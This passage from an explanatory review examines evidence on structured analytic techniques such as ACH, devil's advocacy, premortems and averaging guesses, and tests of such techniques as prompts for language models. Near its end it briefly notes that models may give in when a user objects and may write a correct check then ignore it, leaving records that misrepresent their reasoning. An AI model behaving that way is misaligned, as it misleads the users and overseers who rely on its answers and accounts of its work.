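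Another test, by Whitesmith in 2019, used the version of ACH that the British government teaches its analysts and a scenario based on the Iraqi weapons case. ACH did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. However, the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

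Confirmation bias may also be less common than Heuer feared. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), law students investigating a suspect preferred questions that might clear the suspect, whether or not they had learned ACH. Those who had learned it mostly didn't apply it properly.

More recently, researchers gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets problems designed to reveal how they weighed evidence. About 66% balanced the evidence for and against each explanation, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% followed ACH's recommendation to rely only on contrary evidence. When the credibility of some evidence changed, 98% of those who balanced both sides changed their conclusion as they should have. Only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence did so, though that group had just nine people. The participants already had the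 evidence laid out in an ACH table, which may have helped them.

The layout of the table may also matter. In an experiment with 161 people at a British university, most of them students, participants who read an ACH table were at least as likely to rely only on supporting evidence as to use a better strategy. When the researchers gave each explanation its own row instead of its own column, most participants chose the answer that a better strategy would give. This was a single experiment with only two explanations to compare, but the change is easy to make and seems worth testing on analysts.

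### Opposite biases and added noise

In 2018, Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock criticised structured techniques in general on theoretical grounds. They argued that many biases have an opposite, so a technique that corrects one can create the other. For example, a procedure that makes analysts doubt their favoured explanation helps those who are too sure of it but harms those who already doubt it too much.

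That risk is real, because analysts are often too cautious. Earlier research had found that analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, and that moving their probabilities closer to 0% or 100% removed much of the error. The participants in the graffiti experiment were also too cautious, so more doubt would not have helped them. After the researchers adjusted the participants' answers to add up to 100%, the answers were on average only 13 percentage points away from 50%, while the participants' own reading of the evidence implied answers 33 points away.

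Chang and colleagues also argued that splitting a problem into steps can add noise, meaning variation unrelated to the evidence. Each rating in an ACH table is a small judgment that the analyst might make differently on another day.

For example, suppose two analysts agree that five items count mildly against explanation A and three others count more strongly against explanation B. Both give A five ratings of −1, for a total of −5. One gives B three ratings of −2, for a total of −6, and so ranks A as more likely. The other saves −2 for almost conclusive evidence and gives B three ratings of −1, for a total of −3, and so ranks B as more likely. Their rankings differ only because they use the scale differently.

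The experiments offer some support for this concern. Only one of Dhami and colleagues' 25 ACH users applied the rating scale consistently, compared with four of the nine people in the control group whose consistency they could assess. The lower reliability in the graffiti experiment also supports the concern. Karvetski and Mandel suggest that a technique with many steps can also distract analysts from the problem itself. If so, it would harm the best analysts most and might still help the weakest. Nobody has tested this properly, though it would fit the early result that ACH helped only people without experience.

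### What the agencies published and measured

Artner and colleagues looked for signs of structured techniques in 63 intelligence publications.

| Publications | Reviewed | Openly used a technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council products from July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency documents from 2013 | 20 | 8 |
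| Total | 63 | 18 |

(Two of the council's four used a technique only in a box or an appendix.)

Ten years after the law required structured techniques, about 29% of the publications openly used one. Analysts may have used others without mentioning them. Artner and colleagues thought this unlikely for most of the CIA assessments, because almost all of them included a note on how the analysts had done the research.

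None of the 18 openly used ACH, the technique that the experiments have mostly tested. Ten used alternative scenarios, which describe several ways that events might develop. This was the most common technique in the sample, but the experiments provide little evidence about it.

The papers written with a structured technique covered a wider range of outcomes and were often clearer about their assumptions. Analysts who didn't use one tended to assume that current trends would continue. But a paper built around several scenarios will almost by definition describe several outcomes. The reviewers also knew which papers had used a technique, and the analysts may have chosen techniques for topics that were already more open-ended.

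The review didn't check whether any of the publications turned out to be right. According to interviews in 2014, none of the agencies routinely measured how often analysts used the techniques or what difference they made. Their regular quality reviews didn't assess accuracy either, partly because accuracy is hard to assess fairly. A simple score would reward analysts who had easy questions and penalise those who had to make judgments from poor evidence.

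Other evidence suggests that many analysts did not use the techniques. Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reports a survey of 80 analysts at one US agency, one in three of whom had never used them. Analysts were more likely to use them if they had received training or thought them valuable. Many of Artner and colleagues' interviewees said that the techniques took too long, but Coulthart found no significant link between time pressure and use.

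### The case for the techniques

Coulthart also reviewed a large random sample of research and reached a more favourable conclusion. He found moderate to strong evidence for three of twelve techniques: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. But weighting the evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which counts against ACH's scoring rule. An experiment with 21 graduate students had the same result.

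The review came before the larger ACH experiments, and the earlier experiments were weak. Dhami and colleagues point out that they used small groups, such as 24 employees, 27 junior engineers or nine teams of three students. Some had no suitable control group, and most did not measure accuracy. The later experiments therefore deserve more weight than the review on whether ACH makes analysts more accurate.

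Practitioners value the techniques for reasons other than accuracy. A completed table lets a colleague see how an analyst reached a conclusion and challenge a particular rating. Two people who disagree can use it to find exactly where they differ. These benefits are real only if the conclusion follows from the table. In Dhami and colleagues' experiment, nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached conclusions that didn't match their tables, so a colleague who checked those tables would not have been checking the analysts' actual reasoning.

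Considering more possibilities can also be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve predictions. In 2005, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, described two experiments in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and Pherson replied that agencies use scenarios to show policymakers several futures they might have to deal with, not to predict. That is a reasonable defence, and it would be fair to judge scenarios by whether they left policymakers better prepared, but nobody seems to have measured that.

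Defenders of the techniques also object that the experiments were artificial. Participants worked alone, while agencies often use the techniques in groups. Participants were also given the possible explanations in advance, so the experiments couldn't show whether ACH helps analysts think of one they would have missed. In the Iraq case, the agencies' failure to think of alternative explanations may have mattered more than the lack of a way to score them.

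Dhami and colleagues reply that real problems are messier, and that a technique which doesn't help with an easy problem is unlikely to help with a hard one. This is plausible for combining evidence, which their task tested, but less convincing for remembering it, because a written table should be more useful with hundreds of reports than with twelve facts. The little evidence on groups is not encouraging. In the experiment with nine teams of students, every team used a shared version of ACH and still showed confirmation bias, most strongly when the members had started with similar beliefs. But no team worked without ACH, so the bias might have been worse without it.

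Artner and colleagues suggest ways to get better evidence. Agencies could have some groups of analysts use a technique and others not, then compare their accuracy. They could also go back to factual questions that later events have settled, such as the capabilities of a secret weapon that a country has since used in battle, and check whether the analysts who used a technique came closer to the truth.

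## Does arguing against a view improve human judgment?

Devil's advocacy has a better experimental record than ACH. In devil's advocacy, someone has the job of arguing against the favoured view, whatever that person believes. A 2023 review of three structured techniques found support for devil's advocacy and brainstorming but none for ACH. (Brainstorming works best when people start alone. Five people writing separate lists come up with more distinct ideas than five people talking together.)

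### Appointed critics

In a typical experiment, participants read an expert's plan for a company and then make a forecast or recommend a decision. One group reads only the plan. A second group also reads a critique of the plan's assumptions that offers no alternative, a method called devil's advocacy. A third group also reads a rival plan based on opposite assumptions, which is called dialectical inquiry.

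In 1990 Charles Schwenk, a management researcher, combined the results of such experiments in a meta-analysis. People made better decisions with devil's advocacy than with the expert's plan alone, but the benefit of dialectical inquiry was less clear. Valacich and Schwenk later summarized past research more favorably in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, saying that both techniques had improved group performance.

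This is reasonable evidence that some challenge is better than none. But in many of these experiments the researchers wrote the critique, so they could make sure it contained relevant objections, while a real devil's advocate has to find the weak points first.

In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared both techniques with ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. Judges gave higher ratings to the recommendations of the groups that had argued, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to work together again.

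### Assigned and sincere dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether an appointed critic does as much good as someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one experiment, in which each participant exchanged arguments about a compensation case with three other people, whose arguments the researchers had scripted. Two agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. In some groups, the third argued for a high sum, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases.

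Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these thoughts and noted which were the participant's own and which repeated what someone else had written. With a devil's advocate, participants mostly thought of more support for their original view rather than exploring other possibilities.

An assigned critic can strengthen the original view because people answer the objections without taking them seriously. They end up with more arguments for their own side and may feel that they have considered the alternatives. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that one can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

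That experiment left participants unsure what the devil's advocate believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion was unknown. They measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced, and the sincere dissenter did better than all three. Even the advocate who believed the assigned position did worse than the dissenter, so being told to argue seems to weaken an argument's effect on others.

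Schwenk compared appointed critics with no challenge, so these findings don't contradict his. A group without a sincere dissenter may still benefit from appointing a critic. The findings also don't show that sincere dissent makes people more accurate, because a compensation award has no right answer and a longer list of good ideas doesn't guarantee a good choice.

Better evidence on accuracy comes from a 2006 experiment in which 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, so a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate at first hardly ever chose the best one. Groups whose members disagreed at first chose the best one more often, even when nobody had initially favoured that candidate, and more often still when someone had.

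Disagreement helped here partly because each member had something new to contribute. Debate between models was also most useful to a judge when each model had something new to add.

### An opposing team with its own bias

Sincere opponents can have biases too. In 1976 the CIA let outside experts, who became known as Team B, examine the same secret evidence on Soviet strategic forces as its own analysts. Members of the panel on Soviet aims, led by the historian Richard Pipes, were chosen because they saw those aims as more threatening than the CIA did. The panel concluded that the CIA had underestimated the threat.

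Some of Team B's reasoning would have made any evidence look alarming. The panel found no sign that the Soviet Union had deployed a system for detecting submarines without sound, and suggested that this lack of evidence could mean one was already deployed. It also expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number. In 1989 an internal CIA review found that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast Soviet strategic forces would modernise, so on that question Team B had pushed the CIA in the wrong direction.

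The panel may still have been right that the CIA's analysts were too quick to assume that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. But an opposing team chosen for its conclusions is likely to move an estimate towards those conclusions, whether or not they are correct.

### Considering the opposite

People can also argue against themselves. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested this in two experiments. In one, supporters and opponents of capital punishment judged studies of whether it deters murder. People tend to find fault with a study when they dislike its result. The researchers asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to consider at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite.

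Telling people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair, both in this experiment and in the other one, where people tested their impressions of someone's personality. A request for fairness doesn't tell people what to do differently, and they may believe they are being fair already.

Both experiments measured bias rather than accuracy, and the way the technique works may limit how much it improves accuracy. According to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, people who consider an alternative may average it with their first judgment, or become less certain and move towards the middle. Either would help only people whose first judgment was too extreme.

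Later tests have had modest results. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* tested whether considering the opposite reduces anchoring, the influence of an earlier figure on a later judgment. The technique lowered inflated ratings of a supplier's costs from 6.21 to 5.75 but made little difference to ratings of its service. Even the difference in cost ratings narrowly misses statistical significance in a two-sided test.

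Another experiment, reported in *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, did measure accuracy, by having 293 people judge the guilt of an innocent suspect in a police investigation. Their judgments were no more accurate when they were told to try to disprove their own beliefs, to focus on the evidence instead of the suspect, or to do both. The researchers think the instructions may have been too brief to overcome confirmation bias. That is possible, but critique prompts are usually brief too.

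Evidence from medicine is also limited. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes medical students who used a special format for presenting cases. They suggested more possible diagnoses and justified their decisions more fully, but it is still unknown whether such methods improve diagnosis.

### Imagining that a plan has failed

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down reasons why. The psychologist Gary Klein developed the method. It relies on prospective hindsight, which means imagining that a future event has happened and then explaining it.

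Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) had people explain past and future events that were either certain or only possible. People gave more reasons when the event was certain, whether it was past or future, so the benefit seems to come from treating the outcome as a fact rather than from looking back at it.

The experiment counted reasons but didn't check whether they were correct. Klein's 2007 Harvard Business Review article nevertheless cited it as showing that prospective hindsight makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes.

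Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem by asking 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than a general critique, a list of pros and cons, or a list of cons alone did.

Nobody knew whether this plan would have worked, so the experiment couldn't show whether people were right to lose confidence in it. A better test would use many plans and track how each one turned out. If premortems improve judgment, confidence should fall more for the plans that later fail than for those that succeed.

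### Averaging two guesses

Accuracy is easier to measure with numerical questions. If someone answers such a question twice, the average of the two guesses is often more accurate than either one, an effect called the crowd within.

In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) give an example of when averaging two guesses helps. Suppose the true value is 100 and the guesses are 110 and 80, which are off by 10 and 20. Their average is 95, which is off by only 5 because one guess is too high and the other too low. If the guesses are instead 110 and 120, the individual errors are the same size, but the average is 115, which is off by 15. Both guesses are too high, so their errors don't cancel, and the average is worse than the first guess.

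The same point holds for squared errors, which count large mistakes more heavily:

squared error of the average = mean of the two squared errors − (half the distance between the guesses)²

In both examples the mean of the squared errors is (100 + 400) / 2 = 250. The average's squared error is lower than this by the square of half the gap between the guesses. Guesses of 110 and 80 are 30 apart, so their average has a squared error of 250 − 15² = 25. Guesses of 110 and 120 are 10 apart, so the result is 250 − 5² = 225. For guesses with the same mean squared error, averaging helps more the further apart they are.

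Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then required a second, different answer either immediately or three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) published a plan to repeat the experiment, then ran it with more than 600 students and reported it in *Measuring the crowd within again*. The table shows the average squared error in both studies.

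| Study | Time between guesses | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Original | Three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Replication | None | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Replication | Three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 |

The average was more accurate than either guess in every row, so the effect is real, but it is small. In the replication, averaging two immediate guesses reduced the typical error from about 24 percentage points to 23.

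Second guesses were less accurate than first guesses in all four rows, but averaging the two was more accurate than using the first guess alone. A revised answer can therefore contain useful information even if it is a bad replacement for the original.

The two studies found different effects of waiting. In the original study, averaging the guesses reduced the squared error, compared with the first guess, by 47 without a delay and 95 with one. In the replication, the reductions were 48 without a delay and 50 with one. The formula helps to explain the difference. The delay increased the distance between the guesses in both studies, from about 19 points to 23 in the original and from about 16 to 19 in the replication. But in the replication, the delayed second guesses were much worse than the first ones, which cancelled most of the benefit.

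### One person or two

Much larger samples come from a Dutch casino chain, which held three yearly contests to guess the number of objects in a giant champagne glass for a prize of €100,000. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analysed nearly 1.2 million guesses. Averaging a person's first two guesses reduced the squared error by 16% to 18% when the person made them at the same time, and by about 30% when they were more than five weeks apart. Players chose when to guess, so those who waited may have differed in other ways.

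Averaging five or ten guesses from one person was less accurate than averaging one guess from each of two people. Averaging one person's guesses cancels out random noise but not that person's lasting tendency to guess too high or too low. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimated that, leaving aside what people learned between guesses, these biases contributed about twice as much to the variation between guesses as random noise did.

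Suppose noise contributes 1 unit to the squared error and personal bias contributes 2, for a total of 3. Averaging unlimited guesses from one person removes the noise and leaves an error of 2. Averaging single guesses from two people halves the total to 1.5. Neither method removes a bias that everyone shares, just as a vote among copies of a model can't correct an error they all share.

An average can benefit from opinions that are wrong in different directions. *Promoting Erroneous Divergent Opinions Increases the Wisdom of Crowds* proposes giving half of a crowd a low starting number and the other half a high one. This can make the crowd's average more accurate, although someone who adopted either half's answer might be worse off.

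### Assuming the first guess is wrong

Herzog and Hertwig had people argue against their own first guess to try to make their second guess differ more from it, a method they call dialectical bootstrapping. They asked 101 students to estimate the dates of 40 historical events. About half then had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and guess again. The others simply guessed again.

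Averaging a student's two guesses reduced the error by 4.1% with the dialectical instructions and by 0.3% without them. Averaging a student's first guess with another student's reduced it by 7.1%. Arguing with oneself therefore reduced the error about half as much as asking someone else, though 12 of the 50 students who argued with themselves became less accurate.

In *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, White and Antonakis reanalysed the data and found that the advantage came from how Herzog and Hertwig had measured improvement, which was by the median change over each student's 40 answers. Students without the special instructions repeated their first guess 20% of the time, and each repeat counted as no change. A student who improved on 17 questions, got worse on 15 and repeated the other eight would have a median change of zero, however large the improvements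 were.

White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging, and found that both groups improved by 5.1 years. Herzog and Hertwig accepted in their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013), that the advantage depends on the measure. But they argued that repeated answers should count, because the method is meant to overcome people's reluctance to change their minds. That is a fair description of the method's purpose, but it doesn't show that the extra changes made the students more accurate.

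One step in the dialectical instructions, asking people whether their first guess was too high or too low, may even do harm. Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, ran nine experiments with 8,465 people, who estimated quantities such as the percentage of survey respondents who prefer politics to sports. Everyone had to make a second, different guess, but only some were asked this question beforehand. In the first five experiments, the question made people 3 to 8 percentage points less likely to move their guess in the right direction.

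Someone whose first guess is unusually high will probably guess lower the next time without having to think about it. But if asked whether the first guess was too high or too low, that person may choose wrongly. Gaertig and Simmons found that asking this often led people to make an already extreme guess more extreme. This reduced accuracy on most of the questions but improved it when the true answer was extreme.

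Another approach is to guess again from someone else's point of view. *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People’s Quantitative Estimates* reports five experiments with 6,425 people, some of whom made their second guess as if they were someone they often disagreed with. Combining their two guesses gave better estimates than combining two ordinary guesses. But other researchers reanalysed the data and found no gain. A follow-up with 2,884 people, *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*, found that the method improved accuracy on hard questions and reduced it on easy ones.

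Arithmetic helps explain why. If the true value is 100 and the first guess is 110, any second guess between 70 and 110 makes the average more accurate than the first guess. If the first guess is 102, the second must fall between 94 and 102 to help. So a very different second guess is more likely to hurt when the first is already good, much as revision is more likely to hurt a model that already gets most answers right.

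The same pattern may apply to conversations with AI. *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people's inaccurate predictions* reports a benefit for predictions that were initially inaccurate, so it doesn't show that people should seek disagreement about every prediction.

Opposing guesses look less useful when they replace the first ones. *From inner diversity to outer crowds* compared the accuracy of a crowd's first guesses with that of its second guesses, without averaging each person's two answers. Simply guessing again made almost no difference, and taking the perspective of someone who disagrees did not improve accuracy on average. Dialectical bootstrapping made the crowd less accurate.

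## Do the analysts' techniques help language models?

Structured analytic techniques are written procedures, so anyone can turn one into a prompt. The largest test of such prompts so far found no consistent benefit. It measured how good the models' ideas looked to a judge, not whether they were true.

### HypoArena

In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called HypoArena from 988 finished documents. About two-thirds are research papers in biomedicine, machine learning and social science. The rest are analyses of company results, engineers' accounts of computer outages, and US government accident reports. Language models rewrote each document to keep the facts but remove the conclusions. An accident case, for example, keeps the timeline, equipment readings and maintenance history but leaves out the official cause. Experts checked 60 of the cases and passed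 92%.

Fifteen models then proposed hypotheses that an investigator could follow up. They did this once in a single pass and once with a library of 12 techniques, including ACH, devil's advocacy, a premortem, an assumptions check and brainstorming. Each model chose which techniques to use and in what order, and used the results of each technique in the next.

Another model, Seed 2.0 Pro, compared the submissions in pairs, judging each pair twice, once in each order. It considered how well the hypotheses fitted the facts, how insightful they were and how good their supporting evidence was. Zhong and colleagues turned the verdicts into ratings like those used in chess.

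The techniques raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points and its share of comparisons won from 11.9% to 21.1%. They lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rating by 58 points and its share from 71.8% to 57.1%. Nine models improved and six got worse, but eight of the 15 ratings changed by less than ten points. The change was almost unrelated to how strong a model was without the techniques (a rank correlation of −0.10).

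The effect depended more clearly on the type of case. The table shows changes in rating, calculated from the published scores for each field.

| Model | Science cases | Investigative cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | +33 | +144 | +88 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +10 | +42 | +26 |
| GLM-5.1 | −34 | +72 | +19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +4 | +11 | +7 |
| GPT-5.4 | −11 | +24 | +6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −54 | −34 | −44 |
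| Claude Opus 4.6 | −101 | −15 | −58 |
| Average of all 15 models | −25 | +25 | 0 |

Models had to submit a single hypothesis on science cases but could submit several on investigative cases (finance, outages and accidents). Many of the techniques are meant to generate alternatives, which is more useful when the answer can include them. That is a plausible explanation, but the two groups of cases also differ in subject and kind of evidence.

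Even the gains are open to doubt. Experts made 1,500 comparisons of their own, and their ranking of the models closely matched the judge's overall, though less closely in biomedicine. A second AI judge also broadly agreed. But the experts' ranking lists each model only once, and the second judge was checked only on single-pass submissions, so neither check shows that the first judge was right about the difference the techniques made. The techniques also took extra steps, and Zhong and colleagues didn't test whether several ordinary drafts would have helped as much.

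#### Candidate compression

Zhong and colleagues read the models' working and noticed a failure they call candidate compression, in which a model identifies several plausible explanations but leaves most of them out of its final answer. For example, a model investigating a warehouse fire might weigh the evidence for faulty wiring, a battery, arson and a blocked sprinkler, then submit only the wiring.

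ACH is meant to narrow down a list of hypotheses, so a model that shortens its list may be following instructions. But an investigator needs the other possibilities early on. Zhong and colleagues did not report how often compression happened. It probably wasn't the main reason for Claude Opus 4.6's decline, because that model lost most of its points on science cases, where it had to submit a single hypothesis anyway.

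#### Quality and accuracy

A hypothesis can be specific, insightful, well argued and wrong, so these ratings are weak evidence about errors. Zhong and colleagues also included reference hypotheses, drawn from the original documents, in the ranking, and three models ranked above them without using any techniques. This doesn't mean the three models were closer to the truth. In the accident cases, the reference hypotheses were written under instructions to approach the accident from a different angle than the official cause.

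Researchers could use the accident reports to test accuracy by checking how often a model's list includes the cause that investigators established, with and without the techniques.

### Forecasts with known outcomes

Forecasting gives a clearer measure of accuracy. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried 37 additions to a plain request for a forecast. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on 100 yes-or-no questions about events that were settled after the models' training data ended.

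They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

The table shows how some of the instructions changed the score. Negative numbers are improvements, and an asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts tested.

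| Instruction | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Say how often the event would occur in 100 similar cases | −0.014 | −0.019* |
| Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 | −0.016* |
| State a general principle that could guide the reasoning | −0.011 | −0.015* |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 | −0.014 |
| Premortem | −0.008 | −0.013 |
| Self-critique | −0.004 | −0.009 |
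| Simulated debate | −0.003 | −0.008 |
| Start with a probability and update it by Bayes' rule | +0.030* | +0.025* |
| Propose five answers, evaluate them and pick one | +0.033* | +0.028* |

No prompt reliably improved accuracy in the main analysis, which accounted for some questions being harder than others. The simpler analysis found gains but probably overstates how certain they are, because it treated all the forecasts as separate evidence even though every model answered the same questions. Still, the two instructions with the largest gains both point the model to base rates, which ACH leaves out.

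The harm is better established. An increase of 0.03 would erase most of the models' advantage over always answering 50%. The worst instruction also most resembles ACH, since it tells the model to generate alternatives, weigh them and choose. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models may have imitated Bayesian updating without being able to do it properly. Forecasts made with the Bayesian prompt were also 20 points from 50% on average, compared with 13 for the plain request, which increases the penalty when they are wrong. But asking for step-by-step reasoning also moved forecasts further from 50%, without making them less accurate.

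Some of these prompts differ from the techniques they are named after. In the premortem, the model had to imagine both that the event had happened and that it hadn't, while in Klein's version people imagine only failure. The self-critique took place within a single reply, so it wasn't a separate review.

A second study combined the more promising instructions and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. A prompt that combined base rates, pros and cons, a premortem and imagined scenarios improved the forecasts slightly, but the gain could have been due to chance. A prompt written by expert forecasters, which had the model work through a series of odds, made the forecasts worse by 0.023.

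All of these models are much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested a related idea on newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models gave five estimates in a single reply, instead of one, and weighted each by how likely it seemed. Jhang ran 45 planned tests of whether this changed known biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. Only one change was larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as meaningful, and it was an increase in error by an open model, gpt-oss-120b. In a later experiment, asking for several weighted estimates rather than several unweighted ones raised the average error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points.

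### Looking for failure before judging success

An instruction resembling devil's advocacy produced the most encouraging result. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), AI agents estimated whether finished code would work. Telling some of them beforehand to "actively search for bugs and failure modes" reduced the average gap between confidence and actual success from 42 to 30 percentage points for a GPT model and from 37 to 24 for a Claude model.

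An agent could close some of that gap just by being less confident about everything. Being able to tell working code from faulty code is more useful. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Claude's ability to do this improved from 0.55 to 0.64 and Gemini's from 0.51 to 0.57, while GPT's stayed at about 0.55. Searching for bugs also nearly doubled the number of steps, so some of the improvement may come from the extra work.

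A technique that lowers confidence may suit models better than analysts. Earlier research found that analysts were underconfident in their strategic forecasts, while *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence averaged 88% when their accuracy was 79%. Lowering the models' confidence could bring it closer to their accuracy, but it wouldn't correct any answers.

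None of these studies tested whether ACH itself makes a model's conclusions more accurate.

### An ACH tool built from separate calls

People have built ACH tools with language models anyway. Scott Roberts, who teaches cybersecurity at Utah State University, thinks that structured techniques are worth using but that analysts often lack the time, training or colleagues to use them. His *LLM SATs FTW* (2025) describes a tool that runs ACH in stages. The analyst asks a question, such as who planted the XZ backdoor (malicious code hidden in widely used software). The model lists hypotheses in one call, gives evidence for and against each in a second set of calls, and scores the hypotheses in a third set.

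According to an online summary of the companion blog post, also called *LLM SATs FTW*, the scores run from −5 to +5, and the tool adds them up to rank the hypotheses. The analyst then receives the table as a spreadsheet, adds missing evidence, changes scores and makes the final decision.

Roberts uses separate calls rather than one long prompt because each stage needs the results of the one before; the model must list hypotheses before it can score evidence against them. Separate calls may also make it harder for the model to favour one hypothesis early and then choose evidence to suit it, although nobody has tested this with the tool. They also let a person inspect the list of hypotheses before the model continues, which matters because later stages can't score an explanation that the first one missed.

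Unlike Heuer's ACH, the tool counts evidence for a hypothesis as well as evidence against it, as most of the British analysts did in Dhami and colleagues' experiment. The model also writes the evidence itself, while an analyst using ACH starts with reports from outside. Unless the analyst adds sources, a false belief can shape the hypotheses, the evidence and the scores, and the finished table will look as thorough as it would without the error.

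Roberts presents the tool as an aid to analysts, not a replacement for them. The results slide reads only "Well it depends…", and Roberts reports no measurements of the tool's accuracy.

Another open-source design, *ACH-Grounding (suprathermal, GitHub)*, has the model fill in each cell of the table but uses ordinary code to produce the ranking. This guarantees that the ranking follows from the table, which analysts who use ACH don't always ensure, but the model can still fill in cells incorrectly.

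### What analysts gain and what models gain

Among other things, a technique helps an analyst with memory. Someone with 200 reports can't keep them all in mind, and a table stops early or vivid ones from crowding out the rest. A model has all the evidence in its input while it writes, if it fits, so a table adds less. The HypoArena cases that experts reviewed averaged about 3,000 tokens, or a few pages. A table might help more with a very large file. Roberts built another tool to find the assumptions in a report, but the report was too long for the model and had to go in piece by piece. According to *LLM SATs FTW*, the model then often missed relevant evidence elsewhere in the report.

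A technique also leaves a record of what the analyst considered. Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends ACH for controversial issues, where analysts may want to show that record to others. A model can produce one in minutes, which helps the reader but doesn't improve the model's first answer. The record may also misrepresent how the model reached its conclusion, since models sometimes write a correct check and then ignore it.

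The benefit that is hardest to reproduce with a language model is having a colleague who thinks differently. That colleague may have read other reports or worked in another country, or may simply disagree, and sincere dissent seems to help people more than assigned dissent. A model told to play devil's advocate has been assigned to dissent, and it has the same knowledge as the model that wrote the answer. More copies of the model share many of its errors. HypoArena's version of brainstorming has the model imagine several points of view, such as a technical expert's and a contrarian's, but they all draw on what one model knows. A different model is a better substitute for a colleague, though different models also share errors.

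Career concerns can also discourage analysts from questioning a judgment. Someone who has told a minister that an attack is unlikely may be reluctant to change course, and a junior analyst may hesitate to contradict a senior one. A premortem or an appointed devil's advocate gives people permission to raise doubts. A model has no career to protect, so it doesn't need this permission. But it may give in when a user objects, or rate its own answer too highly because it has just written it. Assigning it to argue the other side could make the first problem worse, because the assignment indicates which conclusion the user wants.

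Unlike an analyst, a model can address the second problem by starting again with no memory of its first answer, which takes only seconds. Someone can also show a fresh copy the answer without the reasoning behind it, as Agarwal did with some of the reviewers in Refute-or-Promote. This removes the influence of the first attempt, but not the errors that come from the model's training.

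## What makes a critique lead to a correction?

A critique leads to a correction only if it identifies a real error and the model then fixes it. Researchers have tried to improve on plain prompting by giving the critic evidence from outside the model, having a separate model review the answer, and training models to revise.

### Evidence from outside the model

Suppose the café asks a model for a program that works out how many packs of six rolls to buy, and the model writes this in the programming language Python:

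```
def packs(rolls):
    return rolls // 6
```

The symbol `//` divides and drops the remainder, so the program orders seven packs for 45 rolls, which leaves the café three rolls short. A model that only rereads the program may approve it, because dividing by six looks right. A model that runs a test gets a message such as "packs(45): expected 8, got 7", which shows that the program fails for 45 rolls and suggests that it should round up.

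The model still has to choose the right repair. If it changes the last line to `return rolls // 6 + 1`, the code passes the test but orders nine packs for 48 rolls, when eight are enough. A second test with 48 rolls would catch this mistake, and `return (rolls + 5) // 6` passes both tests. As with satisfiability problems, a successful check also gives the model a reason to keep its answer.

A retrieved document can do the same for a factual question by supplying a fact that the model never learned. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) tested this with ChatGPT. The model answered a question, searched Google for evidence about its answer, then criticised and revised the answer up to three times. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the answer key, on 500 questions from each of three sets.

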